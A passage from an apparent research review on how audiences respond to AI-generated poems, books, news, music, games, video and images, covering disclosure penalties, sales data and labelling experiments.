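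Perceived authenticity accounted for the penalty in every experiment that measured it. This may not explain much, because asking whether a story feels authentic is close to asking whether a person wrote it. Perceived effort accounted for the penalty almost as well in some of the early experiments. In one, the AI label appeared to raise ratings once the researchers adjusted for effort. Bellaiche's picture data showed a similar reversal, and the same doubt applies here.

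In poetry, the label and the work itself can have opposite effects on readers' judgements. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave 696 people ten poems, five by human poets and five by AI. They told one group that named poets had written all ten, told another that an AI program had, and told a third nothing about who wrote them. Chen and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2026.

| Comparison | Difference on a seven-point scale |
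|---|---|
| AI poems against human poems, source unknown | AI poems 1.12 points higher (5.30 against 4.18) |
| "Named poet" label against "AI program" label | Human label 0.81 points higher |
| Poems a reader believed human against poems the same reader believed AI-written | Believed human 0.89 points higher |

Readers in the third group preferred the AI poems and judged 61% of them to be human-written, compared with 55% of the poems written by people. They identified the source correctly only 47.3% of the time. For each extra point in a poem's rating, the chance that the reader would call it human-written was 11.5 percentage points higher. Similarly, people in the AI Art Turing Test tended to credit their favourite picture to a person.

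If the two effects added up, correctly labelled AI poems would still beat the human ones by about 0.3 points. But that estimate is based on ten poems. The human label also named a poet, so part of the 0.81 points may reflect respect for the poet's reputation, and the AI poems may have been easier to read. The experiment shows that people can prefer AI writing and still mark it down for being AI, but it doesn't show that AI poems are generally better.

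### Books on sale

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran detection software on the full text of 14,419 novels self-published on Amazon and matched them to daily sales. The study covers real purchases, but it can't show how buyers react to labels, because none of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text.

| AI text detected | Share of books | Share of sales |
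|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% |
| Up to 25% of the text | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% |

These shares imply that the average book with a lot of AI text sold about 53% as many copies as the average book with none. Buyers saw no label, so a label can't have caused the gap. The books may be worse, their authors may have fewer loyal readers, or buyers may have recognised the AI style in the free preview. Producers who release dozens of titles a year may also do less to promote each one.

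Many people buy these books. By the second quarter of 2026 they made up roughly 20% of sales, up from almost nothing in early 2023, and the best seller among them sold 80,431 copies. The gap was smaller in genres where more titles are on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Subscribers pay nothing extra to try a book, so they may be less choosy.

As in the stock-image market, human authors can lose income even if readers' tastes don't change. The number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew 9-fold, and average revenue per book fell in seven of eight genres, even for books with no AI text. It rose by 35% in the eighth, fantasy and horror, where AI text arrived latest and spread least. That pattern fits crowding, with more books competing for readers' money, although genres differ in other ways too.

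In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) looked at readers' suspicions rather than sales, using 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers. Only 4.4% of the reviews alleged that AI had written the book. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI, but that was 13 of 37 reviews, all for the same three titles. In every other category it was below 6%.

Some of the accusations were wrong. One reader complained in 2024 that most of a 2018 book was AI-generated, and another made a similar accusation about a 2019 book. Both books came out years before ChatGPT. For these reviewers "AI" seems to have become a word for dull or repetitive prose, much as "slop" has for pictures. Other reviewers gave more concrete reasons, such as an author who didn't seem to exist.

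Dibia found no sign that books accused of being AI-written sold less. Their median position on the bestseller lists was 5.5, against 7.0 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But every book in the sample was a bestseller when Dibia collected the reviews, so the study would have missed any book that fell off the lists after readers accused it.

In March 2026 Hachette pulled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after detection software flagged about 78% of it as AI-generated. *StoryScope* (2026) calls it the first commercially published novel to be cancelled over AI allegations. A publisher that cancels a book is protecting its reputation, so the decision is weak evidence of how many readers would have stopped buying.

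### News, and people who admit using AI

News readers also react to the label. Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments from a 2022 paper titled "News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less". *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people trusted AI-labelled articles less even though they judged them accurate and fair. Listing the articles' sources reduced the gap in trust.

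*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* reports an experiment in which detailed notices about how a newsroom had used AI led people to check sources more often, but also to trust the article less and subscribe less. About two-thirds of the participants still said they preferred detailed notices, so a publisher that followed this preference could lose subscribers.

The distrust extends to the person who makes the admission. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three of the results:

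- students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading
- investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use
- clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

The designer's case is the closest to AI-made pictures, and it is consistent with McGuire's finding that working with AI can lower creators' standing. Trust in the person disclosing AI use fell even when the notice said that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had checked it. Knowing AI well didn't prevent the drop, and a positive view of technology reduced it only slightly.

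Schilke and Reimann suggest that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work done with AI seems less legitimate. Trust fell most when somebody else exposed the AI use. This supports the assumption in the earlier advertiser example that getting caught hiding AI does more damage than labelling it honestly.

Disclosure can also raise trust. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts rated research summaries higher for trust and quality when they knew that AI had helped. Many of them already thought that researchers should disclose AI use, so they may have seen the notice as good practice. When they were unsure of the source, they looked for robotic phrases instead of judging the science. A label can therefore help by removing the need to guess, at least among readers who don't object to AI use.

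*Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that advertising results are also mixed, and that this research on disclosure comes from American, Dutch and British samples. The penalty might be much smaller or absent in Thailand and Indonesia, where respondents to the Ipsos survey were so enthusiastic.

### Music

In the standard experiment, everyone hears the same music and only the stated composer varies. Shank, Stefanik and colleagues (2022), in *AI Composer Bias*, did this with electronic music and found no effect on how much people liked it. They suspected that electronic music already sounds machine-made, so they tried classical excerpts, and people then liked the music less when they thought AI had composed it, though humans had composed all of it.

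Later experiments don't fully fit that explanation. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviews 18 listener studies. In one, 120 people rated the same piano recording lower for liking and quality when the researchers presented it as the work of an autonomous AI piano. In another, 64 people heard AI-made pop songs with randomly assigned labels. The AI label brought no general penalty, and songs labelled as AI-made scored higher for positive emotion.

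*Moral echoes* (Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, 2026) found no penalty for songs attributed to AI, even though singing ought to make listeners care more about the person behind the music. In the experiment, 400 British and American listeners each heard three songs. Half read that the performer was a human musician and half that it was an AI model. The descriptions also said that the performer had done something good, bad or neutral.

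Bad behaviour lowered every rating, from beauty to feeling moved, but it made no difference whether the performer was human or AI. Because the descriptions of behaviour affected ratings, the null result for AI can't simply mean that nobody read them. However, some listeners may have doubted that an AI was singing, and the lyrics were in Norwegian, which hid their meaning. The researchers planned for an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of about 0.3, so they could have missed a small penalty.

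Believing that AI composed a piece of music may change how people experience it, even when it doesn't change how much they like it. In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, listeners imagined fewer and less engaging stories when the researchers credited the same pieces to AI, whether or not AI had composed them. Bellaiche and colleagues similarly found that people saw more of a story in pictures labelled as human-made.

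In experiments by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe at the University of Dayton, 88% of people said they preferred human-made music when asked in general terms. But after listening to an AI-generated song for no more than a minute, they rated it just as highly with an AI label as with a human one. They were still 15–25% less willing to endorse it when it was labelled as AI. Poe says that people like the music but "just don't want to be seen liking it."

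That result supports the view that objections to AI work are mostly talk when it comes to private enjoyment, but not when it comes to public behaviour. A song that people play alone and don't recommend will earn money from those plays but miss the new listeners that recommendations bring.

#### What people stream

Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes unusually detailed figures because it runs its own AI detector. About half of the new tracks it receives are fully AI-generated, according to Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*. 송 (2026), in *Deezer, 하루 9만 곡 밀려드는 AI 음악 검색서 지운다*, reports that nearly 90,000 new AI tracks arrive each day but AI music accounts for only 1–3% of listening.

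The low share doesn't show that listeners reject AI music. Deezer tags AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so fewer people come across them. New AI tracks also compete with decades of familiar songs, and most new human-made tracks get few plays too. For a fair comparison, a streaming service would have to recommend new songs by unknown human and AI artists equally often.

Many listeners don't know when they are hearing AI-generated music. In a poll of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists (Wendel 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Deezer's own data suggest that 57% of people do have some. If both figures described the same listeners, at least 31% would be wrong about their playlists, but Deezer's customers may differ from streaming users in general.

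In the same survey, 80% wanted labels on all AI music and 60% wanted to keep fully AI-generated tracks out of the main charts. Deezer has promised that by the end of 2026 it will add a switch that removes such tracks from search results (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). The share of customers who turn it on will be better evidence than any survey, because it will show how many people dislike AI music enough to change a setting, though it won't count those who object but never open the menu.

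### Games and video

Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, has required developers to declare AI-generated content since January 2024 and shows the declaration on the game's page. Comparing average sales or review scores for games with and without declarations would be a poor way to measure the effect of the notice, because games are not assigned declarations at random. A developer working alone, for example, may use AI because they cannot afford an artist, and would probably sell few copies with or without the notice.

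A more informative study would follow games whose developers added or removed a declaration after release, and compare their sales with those of similar games over the same weeks. Even then, a developer might change the declaration because players had complained, and the complaints themselves could cause any fall in sales.

In the best-known awards dispute, the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes, including game of the year, from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* in December 2025. The developer, Sandfall Interactive, had told the organisers that it hadn't used generative AI, then confirmed that it had used some AI-made art during production. A few small placeholder textures had reached the finished game by mistake, and Sandfall replaced them within days of its release.

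The game had sold about 5 million copies by then and kept the top prize at the larger Game Awards. But it was widely praised and contained a trivial amount of AI, so it is a poor guide to how a game full of generated art would sell. The organisers of the smaller awards were also enforcing a rule against any use of AI, which the developer had said it met. *Creative destruction*, in which players paid as much for simple games after learning that AI had designed them, is better evidence on buyers.

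People view AI-generated video slightly more harshly than AI-generated pictures, according to Meltwater's 2026 survey. The best evidence that labelling a video as AI-generated affects how people react comes from Choi and Magee's experiments with emotional advertisements, since the Ipsos and Syracuse test compared different films rather than different labels.

Viewers also judge video by what it is for. LeeYouk (2026) interviewed four social media users in depth for *Unspectacular Feed*. One enjoyed playful videos that were obviously synthetic, but worried about artists' livelihoods. The same person described struggling to correct a parent who had shared fabricated footage, and had begun to assume that videos were synthetic. Four viewers can't represent the public, but this example shows that someone can enjoy AI video as entertainment and still resent it when it is passed off as real footage.

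Labels on video and images are also unreliable, so a missing label doesn't prove that footage is real. LeeYouk cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which the platforms labelled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard AI markers, and only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified.

### Does an AI-made picture damage what it accompanies?

LeeYouk describes an experiment by Li and Lu in which people trusted a news organisation less when it illustrated a story with a generated image than when it used a photograph. People responded better when the organisation said it had used AI to protect somebody's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money, but even with the privacy explanation, they trusted it less than when it used a photograph.

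In the second, Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed people true and false claims with either generated or human-made images, and tested the effect of labelling the generated ones.

| | Labelled AI-made image | Human-made image |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | People believed it less | People believed it more |
| True claim | People doubted it more | |

Viewers used a label about how the picture was made to judge whether the accompanying words were true. This protected them from some false claims but misled them about other claims. For example, they could doubt a scientist who honestly labels a generated illustration of a real discovery, or more readily believe a liar who uses a genuine but irrelevant photograph.

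Creators seem to expect viewers to skip posts they think AI made. One creator LeeYouk interviewed makes posts about finance and sometimes uses AI to extend a magazine picture to fit the layout. This creator didn't disclose the edits, fearing that viewers would assume AI had made the entire post and scroll past.

Some of this distrust is reasonable. One reviewer in Dibia's study complained that a gardening guide had photos of the wrong plants, and said AI had generated the book. A photo of the wrong plant is good evidence that nobody checked the pages, so a reader has reason to doubt the planting advice too. A decorative AI-generated drawing of a watering can gives much less reason for doubt, because a writer can use one and still check every fact.

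Neither experiment tested a shop listing or a charity appeal, where the picture is partly evidence of what the money will buy. The existing evidence on shops is mixed. Most people in the Photoroom poll said generated-looking images would lower their trust in a marketplace, but the Taboola study found no clear difference in purchases after a click.

A charity has more to lose, because donors who learn that the child in its appeal doesn't exist may doubt that the clinic does. But many charities have a good reason to avoid photographing vulnerable people, and Li and Lu's result suggests that explaining this would soften the reaction. A charity could measure the effect on donations by sending the same letter to randomly chosen groups of supporters with a photograph, a labelled generated image or no picture.

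### Four features that might govern the reaction

Four differences between media could explain why the penalty appears in some and not in others: whether the audience wants contact with a maker, whether the work is mainly useful or expressive, how easily people notice AI, and whether factual accuracy matters. The first four rating columns in the table are judgments, not measurements.

| Work | Contact with a maker | Useful or expressive | AI noticed without a label | Facts at stake | Effect of knowing AI made it |
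|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories and poems | Important | Expressive | Rarely | No | Lower ratings, no clear fall in payment |
| News | Moderate | Useful | Rarely | Yes | Less trust |
| Research summaries for experts | Slight | Useful | Sometimes | Yes | More trust in one study |
| Classical music | Important | Expressive | Rarely | No | Lower liking |
| Electronic and pop music | Varies | Expressive | Rarely | No | Often none |
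| Simple games | Slight | Expressive | Rarely | No | No detectable fall in payment |
| Stock images | Slight | Useful | Varies | Sometimes | Many sales despite labels |

The idea that people want contact with a maker fits most of the rows. It explains why people would mind a machine composing a sonata more than a dance track, and why subscribers to a stock library hardly seem to mind. It fits *Moral echoes* less well, since a singing voice is about as personal as music gets. Perhaps listeners want contact with particular people whose music they already love, and felt no such attachment to the singer of three unfamiliar songs in a foreign language.

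Whether a work is useful or expressive explains the reaction less well. When Raj and colleagues asked people to judge a passage on its objective quality, they minded AI no less, which is hard to explain if people object to AI only in expressive work. News also suffers a penalty, although it is useful. The haiku mugs in the *Valuing AI Art* auctions are hard to classify because the mug is useful and the poem is expressive. A better test would present the same text for two different uses, such as a greeting-card verse and an aid to remembering the planets.

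Without a label, people can penalise AI work only if they notice that AI made it. This is hard with music. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, Chang and Jing (2026) asked 71 musically trained listeners whether a human or AI had composed each of 18 short melodies, and their guesses were only very weakly related to the truth. Writing isn't much easier. Murray and Tersigni say in Open Forum that even trained writing teachers couldn't reliably tell AI essays from human ones in their research. People are much better at spotting AI portrait photographs, so a seller risks more by using an unlabelled AI portrait than an unlabelled AI jingle.

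When facts are at stake, people have a practical reason to care about the source, since a generated picture of a flood can't show that a flood happened. The surveys and experiments agree best on this feature. People objected more to AI-made pictures in news than in advertising, and both experiments LeeYouk describes found that pictures affected trust in the source or belief in the claims. The audience still matters, as the machine-learning experts showed.

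The features also overlap, so they are hard to separate by comparing whole media. News differs from fiction in its reliance on facts, its length, its writers and its readers. Researchers could learn more by showing the same labelled AI-made picture above a news report to some people, above a short story to others and beside a product to the rest. If trust fell only for the report, concern about facts would be the likely reason, but if it fell most for the story, the wish for a human maker would be a better explanation.
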